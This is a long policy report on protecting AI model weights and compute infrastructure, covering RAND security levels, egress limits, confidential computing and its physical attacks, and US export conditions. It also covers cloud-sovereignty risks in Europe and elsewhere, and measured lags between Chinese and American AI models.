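| Limits on outgoing data | The network lets data out only slowly | An intruder who has already reached the weights | Someone who carries out a disk |
| Hardware root of trust | The machine refuses to start altered software | An intruder who changes the firmware to stay hidden | Flaws in genuine software |
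| Vetting of staff and suppliers | The operator checks backgrounds and tracks deliveries | A planted employee or a tampered server | A trusted employee who changes sides |
| Physical protection | Guards, locks and alarms surround the machines | Someone who wants to open or remove a server | Anyone attacking over the network |

Access control must also protect the keys that sign login tokens. An operator can keep such a key in a hardware security module, a device that signs tokens on request but never releases the key. An intruder might misuse the device while inside the network, but could not steal the key and keep forging tokens with it, as Storm-0558 did with a Microsoft key.

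A hardware root of trust is a small program and a key that the maker builds into a chip so that nobody can change them later. When the machine starts, this program checks the signature on the next piece of software and runs it only if the signature is valid. That software then checks the piece after it, and so on up to the operating system. The checks do not catch mistakes in software with a valid signature.

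In January 2025, the US government set out guidelines for foreign data centres whose operators wanted American chips without a licence for each shipment. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* reproduces them. The guidelines required windowless server rooms and either a round-the-clock guard patrol or a perimeter alarm with a response within 15 minutes. Operators had to stop depending on advanced Chinese AI chips and networking equipment. They also had to record who held each shipment of chips on its way to the site, and report any theft or tampering within 30 days.

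The staffing rules also barred anyone who had worked for the Chinese government, armed forces or intelligence services from entering the data centre without an escort. Former employees of any Chinese company, including private ones such as ByteDance, needed extra vetting for continuing ties. In Johor, where Chinese companies build and rent much of the data-centre capacity, this vetting requirement would have covered many experienced candidates.

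### Limiting outgoing data

A model's weights are a large file, and the answers it gives are small. An operator can therefore restrict the flow of data out of a cluster without disturbing most legitimate work. The time a thief needs is

time = size of the file in bits ÷ outgoing bits per second

A trillion weights at one byte each make a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits.

| Outgoing rate | Time to copy one terabyte |
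|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days |
| 0.5 megabits a second | 185 days |

The theft could be finished overnight at the fastest of these rates, but at the slowest the intruder would have to stay hidden for half a year, and the developer might have replaced the model by then.

The American guidelines required operators to work out how fast each connection to the weights needed to send data and to cap it at that rate. If the weights could still leak out within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow interface, for purposes such as answering questions or fine-tuning.

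At about 63 kilobytes a second, copying a one-terabyte model out of a data centre would take six months. At four bytes a token, that rate equals roughly 16,000 tokens a second, which a popular service easily exceeds. A service that sends out a million tokens a second could leak the whole model in under three days if an intruder disguised the weights as answers. A limit on each account helps much more, because a single customer who receives 100 tokens a second would need 79 years to collect a terabyte.

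Where outbound data is limited, a thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the model weights. Storing each weight in four bits instead of eight halves the time, usually with a small loss of quality. Developers also have to move finished weights to the sites that run them, which requires a fast, closely guarded exception to the limit. Many cloud customers expect to download their own data quickly, so a provider can't impose a low limit on everyone.

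The limit does not protect ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) examines the theft of methods and design knowledge, which an employee can sometimes pass on in a short conversation. It identifies 44 ways to attack this knowledge and proposes a separate set of five security levels. A competitor might gain more from learning how to train a model more cheaply than from a copy of weights that will be out of date in a year.

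### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for the security of model weights comes from RAND, an American research institute. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines five levels, each by the kind of attacker that a developer could probably stop. The report also identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates which attackers could manage each one, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

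| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A few days and up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
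| SL5 | The same agencies' highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The step from SL3 to SL4 matters most in the contest between the United States and China, because at SL4 a developer begins to withstand attacks by states. A company can get most of the way to SL3 with known methods, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them. Nevo and colleagues thought SL5 would need new technology and help from the government's security agencies.

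In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker points out that developers don't publish where they stand on this scale. The speaker adds that model weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own machines and laptops, where a data centre's defences don't protect them.

When Anthropic introduced stricter protections in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls, including a limit on outgoing data, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. It excluded the most capable state attackers and insiders who already had lasting access to the systems that process weights. That target resembles SL3 but is weaker on insiders. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends RAND's levels for models with particular dangerous abilities, but these recommendations do not show that a level is in place.

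Outside auditors check cloud companies, but mostly against general security standards. The strictest American standard for civilian government work is FedRAMP High, which the January 2025 guidelines build on by adding rules for model weights. Such audits confirm that certain controls exist but don't show how well they would withstand an attack by a state. Microsoft's cloud had federal authorisation when Storm-0558 broke into officials' mailboxes.

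No developer has publicly shown that it meets SL4 or SL5. Detailed requirements for SL5, the top level, first appeared in 2026 in the first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. It argues that AI companies need their own standard, one that lets researchers work productively. A proposal published by the Institute for Progress (IFP) calls for a national sprint to reach SL5, which suggests that the leading companies are not close to it.

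### How confidential computing works

Most of these defences protect a customer from outsiders but leave the cloud provider able to read everything. Confidential computing is meant to remove that exception. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, that even the machine's administrator can't look into. For an AI model on rented chips it works like this:

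1. The processor starts a protected virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that never leaves the processor. The AI chip switches to a matching mode and encrypts its traffic with the processor.
2. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, adds a random number that the customer has just sent, and signs both with a secret key from the factory. The AI chip signs a similar statement about itself. This is called attestation.
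3. The customer checks that the signatures belong to genuine chips with current firmware, and that the fingerprint matches the software it expected.
4. Only then does the customer send the key to its encrypted weights, over a connection that ends inside the protected area.
5. The protected machine decrypts the weights, does the work and encrypts the results before they leave.

Customers who use confidential computing must trust the chipmaker and their own software. A dishonest administrator can still switch the machine off but sees only encrypted data. Confidential computing doesn't prevent a customer's own program from leaking secrets, or an outsider from collecting a model's answers to build an imitation.

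How much confidential computing slows an AI model depends on how much data has to leave the chip. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) ran language models on Nvidia's H100 generation and found a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical queries, and almost none for large models with long texts. The arithmetic inside the chip ran about as fast as before. Nearly all the delay came from encrypting data moving between the processor and the AI chip, and it was small because a question and its answer are only a few kilobytes.

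Training is much harder to protect without slowing it down, because the chips exchange corrections after every step. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that with four protected chips a training step took eight times as long on average and 41.6 times as long in the worst case, a slowdown few developers would accept. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can encrypt the links between chips in hardware, and by the company's own figures they run nearly as fast with protection as without. If that holds for large clusters, it would remove the main practical objection to protected training.

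### The physical attacks of 2025

In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. According to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), the attacker places a small device between a memory module and its slot, and must also control the operating system's core. The attack itself takes about three minutes. The device costs about $1,000, according to a timeline on the personal site Unmitigated Risk.

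The weakness is that the processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so someone who watches the memory traffic for long enough can work out secrets without breaking the encryption. The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025) reports that researchers recovered the keys that sign attestations, in some cases from fully updated machines.

A stolen attestation key is worse than one compromised server because its holder can falsely certify that a machine is protected, and the customer will then send its model weights to an unprotected machine. This method defeated Nvidia's protection without breaking into the AI chip, because the protection also relies on the processor beside the chip. SecurityWeek explains that two slightly earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works on the DDR5 memory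 in current servers.

Intel and AMD published advisories saying that confidential computing does not promise protection against physical attacks, and AMD said it planned no fix. Nvidia also excludes physical attacks. The makers are right that a hacker on another continent can't carry out such an attack, and a well-guarded data centre makes it difficult for a visitor. But many customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the operator, whose technicians open servers every day. A 15-minute guard response would also be too slow to stop an intruder already at the machine.

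Software attacks have broken the same protections. Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, which defeated one of AMD's protections in 2023, and HyperTheft, which extracted model weights in 2024 by observing changes in encrypted memory. Chipmakers can often fix such flaws with an update, but TEE.fail exploits behaviour built into the hardware, so a real fix will probably require new processors.

Customers can reduce the risk in the meantime by accepting attestations only from machines they know to be in a particular guarded building. A key extracted from a server elsewhere would then be useless. Confidential computing is still useful against remote intruders and curious administrators, but it does not replace physical security for a developer worried about attacks by a state.

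### Checking work that the provider cannot read

Governments want cloud companies to watch for forbidden uses, but confidential computing prevents the companies from inspecting the programs their customers run. Billing records and power readings can still reveal the size of a job and often whether it is training a model. They can't show exactly what the program does, so an operator relying on the November 2026 rule's exemption for recommendation systems would have to trust ByteDance's assurance that it used the chips only to recommend videos.

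Attestation could let a cloud operator verify what a customer is running without seeing the customer's data, because a chip can sign a statement about a job without revealing the data. An auditor could inspect ByteDance's recommendation program once and record its fingerprint. The operator could then use the chips' signed statements to check that they were running that program and nothing else. The same method could report only the number of operations in a training run, or only that a model's weights had not changed, which would show that the customer was running a finished model.

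*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to verify training runs under international agreements. Chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they were working on. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors would later repeat small parts of it to check whether the declared data and settings produced those weights. They would need to examine only a sample of the chips, because a very large run leaves traces on many of them.

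These schemes have practical problems. Engineers change their programs constantly, and each change alters the fingerprint, so the auditor would have to either approve new versions quickly or approve a fixed outer program that limits what the code inside it can do. Somebody must also account for every chip, because otherwise a customer could run the approved program on half of them and train a chatbot on the others.

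If a Malaysian operator secretly serves a Chinese customer, both want the attestation to be false, and the operator has the access to the servers that a physical attack requires. Attestation is therefore most useful when an honest operator wants to check its tenant.

### Security as a condition of chip exports

Washington can demand better security abroad because foreign operators want American chips. In autumn 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* opened an existing programme for trusted buyers to data centres. Once an operator had passed one thorough review, exporters could ship chips to its approved sites without applying for a licence each time. *Export License Exception Expanded*, a summary by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, presents this as a way to cut paperwork and raise standards of physical and cyber security together.

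Validated end-user approval covered particular buildings. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, an operator could move chips within a country only between its own approved locations. That would have made it harder to pass servers to a friendly company nearby.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 then split the programme into universal and national approvals and attached the detailed security guidelines. Baseline obligations were due to apply from 15 January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). An accredited outside assessor would have had to confirm each year that the operator met them, and the operator would have had to report the chips at each site every six months. BIS never enforced the rule, but the government's online edition of the regulations still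 listed the guidelines in July 2026 (eCFR, *Applications (Classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*).

It is less clear what is left of the programme after the November rule. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter, reports that BIS removed the entire framework for data centres. Morrison Foerster writes that the rule removed "most of" the diffusion rule, and does not mention the programme in its list of main changes. BIS created the programme in a separate rule three months before the diffusion rule, so repealing only the diffusion rule's changes would restore the simpler 2024 version. Gayed's reading is more specific and may well be correct, but an operator would want to check the amended regulation before relying on either.

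The special protection for weights no longer has a legal basis, because it applied only to models in export category 4E091, which BIS abolished in November. Even if the guidelines had survived unchanged, the six-month test would no longer cover any model.

The US now imposes security conditions mainly through individual licences. The Gulf approvals of 2025 included them, and so do licences for China, as Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) notes. The China policy, set out in the Federal Register (2026), requires exporters to certify that the recipient "has demonstrated sufficient security procedures". The law firm Pillsbury lists physical security among the points to cover. The word "sufficient" gives BIS far more discretion than a rule about windows and guard patrols would, and an operator can't know in advance what BIS will accept.

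In the five countries now subject to licensing, the security requirements are uneven. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a Malaysian company to secure its servers properly before it receives any chips. But the exemption for American companies, as BIS summarises it, depends only on reporting, so this part of the rule doesn't require the same security from an American company in the same industrial park.

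## Dependence on foreign clouds

A country that rents computing from a foreign company can lose control of it even if nobody breaks in. A foreign court may order the company to hand over data, the company may stop the service, or the machines may fail. In Europe these risks centre on a few American firms. According to the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), three non-EU companies hold more than 70% of the European cloud market. EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered.

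### Which countries have AI chips

Most countries have no public cloud with AI chips on their territory. In *人工智能计算主权*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu examined nine cloud companies to find out how much AI compute each country hosts, who owns the data centres and who makes the chips. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they counted 225 cloud regions (clusters of large linked data centres), and 132 of these had AI chips. The 132 regions were in only 33 countries, of which 24 had chips suitable for training and nine had only chips for inference. Brazil was the only one of the 33 in South America.

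An earlier study by the same researchers, *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024), calls countries with training chips the Compute North, those with only inference chips the Compute South, and the rest the Compute Desert. On the newer figures, roughly 160 countries are in the Compute Desert.

The count leaves out public supercomputers, private clusters and most neoclouds, so some "desert" countries do have AI chips. It also counts a country with one modest site the same as one with a hundred large ones. Epoch AI's import data show the imbalance better. They indicate that only 18% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to countries other than the United States and China.

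Hosting a data centre doesn't give a government control over it, because the company that runs it may answer to another state. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total. It takes investment as a rough measure of computing capacity.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of value, AI projects |
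|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | negligible | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run three-quarters of the projects with a known operator, measured by value (48 divided by 64). The true share could be quite different, because a third of the value has no known operator and Chinese projects are underreported. The data also end in the third quarter of 2024, before the large Gulf agreements.

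### What American law can demand

In 2013 American investigators demanded emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused, arguing that an American warrant did not reach data abroad, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress ended the dispute in March 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires providers under American jurisdiction to produce data in their possession or control, wherever it is stored. The US Justice Department says the act only confirmed an established principle, according to Willkie's *DOJ Offers Guidance on the CLOUD Act* (2019), though the 2016 ruling suggests the principle was less established than the department claims.

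The CLOUD Act is narrower than its reputation in Europe suggests. Investigators need a warrant, subpoena or court order, and the act does not give them power over companies outside American jurisdiction or let officials shut down a service. Inside Privacy's *Department of Justice Releases White Paper on CLOUD Act* explains that the Justice Department expects American courts to weigh the interests of both countries if an order conflicts with foreign law. The department also advises prosecutors to ask an organisation for its own data, where possible, before going to its cloud provider.

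The act doesn't require a provider to decrypt data it can't read. A ministry that encrypts its archive and keeps the key would therefore expose very little. This works well for storage but not for AI, because chips have to process readable data. A customer training a model would need confidential computing, which is vulnerable to someone with physical access to the servers.

American intelligence agencies can also use the separate surveillance law that may deter Chinese companies from renting computing power in the United States. That law does not require a warrant for each target. Foreign providers can also fall under American jurisdiction, so a French cloud company with substantial business in the United States might have to comply.

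In June 2025, French senators asked Microsoft to guarantee that it would never pass data from French schools, town halls and other public bodies to the US government. Heise's *Not sovereign* reports that Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal director, could not give that guarantee. "If we are compelled, we provide the data," he said, according to ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act*. He added that this had never happened to such data. Techzine's *As expected, Microsoft cannot guarantee data sovereignty in the EU* notes that Microsoft also repeated its promise to challenge American demands for European data. If it lost such a challenge, it would have to comply.

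The risk is probably small for a town hall's records, but it is more serious for a defence ministry or for an AI developer whose work interests American intelligence agencies.

### When a provider stops the service

Nayara Energy, an Indian company part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, runs a refinery that can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day. The EU sanctioned the company on 18 July 2025, and within ten days Microsoft had suspended services to Nayara, including staff email. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court and turned to an Indian email provider, Rediff, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*.

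Nayara blamed the suspension on Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the European sanctions and complained that it had lost access to its own data (WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025)). It also argued that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services within days. It said it was committed to its customers in India and was discussing the matter with the EU (Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*). Nayara then withdrew its petition (Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*), so no judge decided whether the suspension was lawful.

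The refinery did cut production that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. An American company cut off an Indian one because of European law, so the risk of depending on foreign clouds does not come only from Washington.

The other well-known case is disputed. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but acknowledged that it had been in contact with the court about disconnecting the sanctioned official. Both statements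 can be true if only Khan lost his email, but they leave unclear whether Microsoft or the court decided to disconnect him. The court has since chosen to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source German product.

In both cases, sanctions put pressure on the provider, but someone still had to decide what the sanctions covered. Providers have good reason to interpret them broadly, because serving a forbidden customer can bring heavy penalties, while refusing a permitted one usually loses only that customer's business.

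A provider can also withdraw services when no sanctions require it to. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that the Israeli military was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said its terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

None of these customers lost a training cluster. Nayara could find another email service in days, but a developer that lost 10,000 linked AI chips might wait months for replacements. The developer can limit the damage by regularly copying the partly trained model's weights to storage that another company controls.

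### The Amazon outage of October 2025

On 20 October 2025 a software fault in Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted websites and apps around the world, including those of British banks and the British tax authority. The fault began in the system that keeps the network addresses of DynamoDB, a widely used Amazon database. One program applied a new list of addresses, but a second, slower program then overwrote it with an old list. A clean-up process deleted the old list, leaving the database with no address.

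Engineers restored the database in about three hours, but services that depended on it took about 15 hours in all to recover. Amazon switched off the faulty automation worldwide until it could fix it.

Some of Amazon's global functions, such as changes to users' permissions, depended on its data centers in Virginia even for customers whose data were elsewhere. A European government can therefore keep all its data in Frankfurt and still have trouble when something breaks in Virginia.

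### War damage in the Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf states. On 1 March, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, a data-centre advisory body, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*).

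Amazon first wrote that "objects" had struck a site and caused "sparks and fire", according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, which counted about 60 disrupted services. The company confirmed the drone strikes nearly 36 hours after first reporting problems, according to The Stack. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Outages affected Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, the Dubai bank Emirates NBD and the ride-hailing company Careem (EMARKETER's *Drone attacks on Middle East AWS facilities disrupt UAE digital services, fintechs*). The disruption lasted at least ten days in both the UAE and Bahrain, according to an unsigned article, *Iranian drone strikes disrupt AWS data centers in UAE and Bahrain*.

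Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, separate data centres that can take over from one another after a local fire or power cut. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, drone strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE region and impaired one in Bahrain. Customers who had spread their systems across zones, as providers recommend, had prepared to lose only one, but zones in the same small country are all within range of the same drones.

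Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked the Bahrain site because it hosted American military work. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the US military did use Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations. Any civilian customer of an American cloud could suffer from such an attack, because the provider doesn't tell customers who else uses the building.

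Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East* reports that Amazon urged customers to move critical work out of the region. A bank can't easily follow that advice if its regulator requires it to keep its records in the country. A rule meant to protect data from foreign governments can then stop the bank from moving it to safety. Ukraine faced the same problem in February 2022 and changed its law shortly before the Russian invasion so that government data could move to clouds abroad. Estonia had prepared earlier by keeping copies of important state records in a data centre in Luxembourg that has protections similar to an embassy's.

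The danger is greater for AI than for ordinary records because a country can't cheaply keep a spare cluster abroad. At the price Indosat paid, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips costs about $3 million, perhaps a hundred times as much as an attack drone. The planned campus in Abu Dhabi would have thousands of these racks in one place.

### What a sovereign cloud protects against

A sovereign cloud is a cloud service designed so that a foreign state or company can't read its data or switch it off. Some versions achieve this much more fully than others. At one end, an American company keeps data in the customer's country and hires local staff. Amazon, for example, is spending €7.8 billion on a separate European cloud based in Brandenburg, Germany. In the middle, a local company runs American software. Bleu, owned by the French firms Orange and Capgemini, does this with Microsoft's software. At the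 other end, a local company controls both the service and the software.

The first kind does the least to solve the legal problem, because the parent company remains under American jurisdiction. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveyed products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, and found that they increase domestic control but often shift dependence rather than remove it. Customers of any sovereign cloud also have to pay, directly or through taxes, for duplicated staff, audits and data centres.

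The European Commission's proposal would turn these differences into four levels of assurance. The last column is an interpretation of the criteria, because nobody has applied them yet.

| Level | Main requirements | Could an American-owned provider qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | EU-based company, with infrastructure and data in the EU | Yes |
| 2 | All staff in the EU, an outside audit, and measures to prevent foreign access, disruption and compliance with foreign sanctions | Only with very strong separation from its parent |
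| 3 | EU ownership and control, and staff with EU citizenship | Only if the Commission approves its home country |
| 4 | As level 3 with no exception for approved countries, plus control over all software | No |

An American company would find level 2 hard to meet, because it would have to demonstrate that its parent's government can't access customer data. Microsoft could not guarantee this when Carniaux testified to the French Senate. For level 3, the Commission could approve a country only if, among other conditions, that country can't compel providers to degrade or disrupt service. The United States probably fails this condition because of its sanctions law. Level 4 would also exclude Bleu, because Microsoft controls how its software develops.

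Even level 1 would probably exclude Chinese providers. It bars companies whose home country requires them to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited those flaws, and China has had such a rule since 2021.

The rule against foreign sanctions might have helped the International Criminal Court's prosecutor if the court had been covered, but it would not have helped Nayara, because the proposal lets providers comply with sanctions that are legitimate under EU law.

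The European Commission's annex to the proposal explicitly excludes hardware from the criteria for all four levels, so a level 4 cloud could in principle use only American chips. But Nvidia's chips need Nvidia's software. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) says that a level 4 provider must show that no foreign company controls the development of any software component. Read literally, this requirement would exclude every cloud that runs AI on Nvidia chips with Nvidia's drivers. Legislators will have to make an exception or accept that level 4 is unavailable for most advanced AI.

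### How far the EU proposal would reach

Public bodies would have to buy cloud services of at least level 1, and of a higher level only where a risk assessment finds that their work matters to public order. Operators of essential services such as energy and health care could carry out similar assessments, and the Commission might later require these assessments in some sectors. Most private companies could still rent from any provider.

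Public buyers would also have to favour bids that strengthen European technology, but according to Inside Global Tech's interpretation of the proposal, the suggested maximum for this is 15 points out of 120. A European provider with all 15 points could still lose to an American one that is moderately cheaper or better.

Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, argue that the proposed law is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build a European alternative. They object that the proposal treats dependence as a problem of information security. The objection is reasonable, because a provider can pass a security audit without having the money or customers to compete with Amazon. The Commission would reply that the proposal also speeds up construction. It aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, with faster permits in special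 zones.

*Cloud and AI development act* (European Parliament Research, 2026) reports that some objectors, mostly from outside the EU, call the proposal discriminatory. Members of the European Parliament broadly favoured greater European control in November (Euronews, *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure*, 2026). The law was still a proposal on 18 November 2026, and most of it would apply a year after it came into force, so it is unlikely to change public purchasing before 2028.

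### National and shared clusters

A state can avoid foreign operators by running its own machines, as the builders of public supercomputers do. Suppose a government buys 10,000 Blackwell chips at Indosat's price. The hardware would cost about $430 million, and the chips alone would draw 10 megawatts. They would have about as much computing power as 25,000 H100s. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they would take about 117 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Such a cluster could train a useful national model or keep essential services running in a crisis, but it could not keep up with companies that have twenty times as many chips.

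The government would own the chips, so they would keep working under an American export ban, but the ban would cut off replacements and perhaps software updates. At their recent pace, the leading AI supercomputers become 16 times as fast every three years, so a country that could buy no new chips would fall far behind before its old ones wore out.

Several countries could share the cost. Ten governments that each contributed $430 million could together afford the equivalent of 250,000 H100s, nearly half of what xAI had in Memphis at the end of 2025. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* recommends pooled computing for countries other than the United States and China. The goal is for them to have enough capacity of their own to leave a foreign provider if they had to, not to become self-sufficient. The EU proposal includes a smaller version, a federation through which public bodies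 could lend one another idle capacity.

A shared cluster is still located in one member's territory, and the other members have to trust the host not to take priority in an emergency. Spreading the machines over several countries would solve that problem for inference, but would make them much less useful for training a large model. Pooling also doesn't remove the dependence on American chips, though the group might negotiate better terms by placing one large order.

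Brookings (2026) favours a cheaper approach that it calls "managed interdependence". Governments would list what they depend on at each layer, from minerals to models, use several suppliers, and insist on technical standards that make it easy to switch between them. This would have helped in a case like Nayara's, but it would help less with AI chips, because there are few alternative suppliers and most are American.

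### Chinese clouds as an alternative

Chinese providers are already important in some poorer countries. Richardson and colleagues found eight countries where Chinese companies were the only identified operators by value, compared with 26 for American companies. Chinese operators were concentrated in African countries such as Ghana, Zambia and Senegal, and in South Asia.

Renting from Alibaba or Huawei reduces a customer's exposure to American courts but adds exposure to Chinese ones, since China also makes its companies hand over data wherever they store it. Using both countries' clouds would protect the customer from losing everything to one government's sanctions, but it would also give both governments a way to reach some of the customer's data.

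Chinese clouds have little advanced AI capacity to offer abroad, because Huawei makes too few chips and Chinese customers want most of them. Nvidia chips in a Chinese cloud remain subject to American export law, and Huawei's may be too. In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using certain of Huawei's Ascend chips could violate export controls, because their makers had probably used American technology without permission.

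## What limits on compute have done to Chinese AI

The United States restricts chip exports on the theory that Chinese developers with less compute will build weaker models, or build equally good ones later. This is plausible because a developer short of chips has to train smaller models, test fewer ideas and choose between research and serving its customers. But the theory is hard to test because nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips after 2022.

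While the controls were in force, Chinese developers rented the equivalent of roughly a million H100 chips abroad, bought more chips from Huawei and used smuggled chips, which make up about a third of the country's compute by Epoch AI's median estimate. They also learned to train models with less compute. A small gap between Chinese and American models could therefore mean that compute matters little, or only that Chinese developers got it despite the controls. A large gap would not prove that the controls work, because China's leading AI firms would probably have bought fewer chips than their American rivals even in a free market. The top six earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together.

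### How far Chinese models trail

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index and uses it to compare the United States and China from 2023 onwards. The first chip controls date from October 2022, so the comparison doesn't cover the period before them. Epoch AI also compares open models with closed ones, which roughly indicates the gap between the two countries because the leading open models are Chinese.

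The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), borrows a method from school exams. It treats models as students and tasks as questions, and estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each task so that this formula fits the results as closely as possible:

probability of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − capability))

A Chinese model's lag is the time since an American model of similar capability came out. CAISI measured this lag for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from a Beijing company.

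| Source | Models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | best Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own tests, cited by CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 2 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | about 6 months |
| Epoch AI | best open and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

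The two results for V4 Pro differ because they rely on different tests. The model scored 96 or 97%, close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on three mathematics contests with public questions. It scored 44%, against 78% for GPT-5.5, on an unpublished test that requires a model to rewrite programs in another language. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the longer lag is more believable. CAISI belongs to the same department as the office that writes the chip controls, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results.

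A lag measured in months also shrinks when American progress speeds up, even if the gap in capability stays the same. The open models in Epoch's comparison were 8 points behind on average, only slightly less than the 8.7 points between Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025. The shorter lag may therefore not mean that Chinese developers have closed the gap. Caixin Global (2026) reports a performance gap of only 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index, but that figure does not show how long the gap would take to close.

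Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came closer to the US frontier than most Chinese models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it ranked third on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind two American models. It did much worse at hacking tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) places it significantly below the most recent leading models.

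All these comparisons use models that developers have released or let others test. According to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026), Tang Jie, chief scientist of Z.ai, warned in January that the real gap may be widening because American companies keep many models to themselves.

### What Chinese developers say about the shortage

At the same conference, Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones. Meeting daily demand took up the vast majority of his own team's compute, which left little for research. According to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek has repeatedly said that compute is its biggest constraint, most formally in a technical paper of December 2025.

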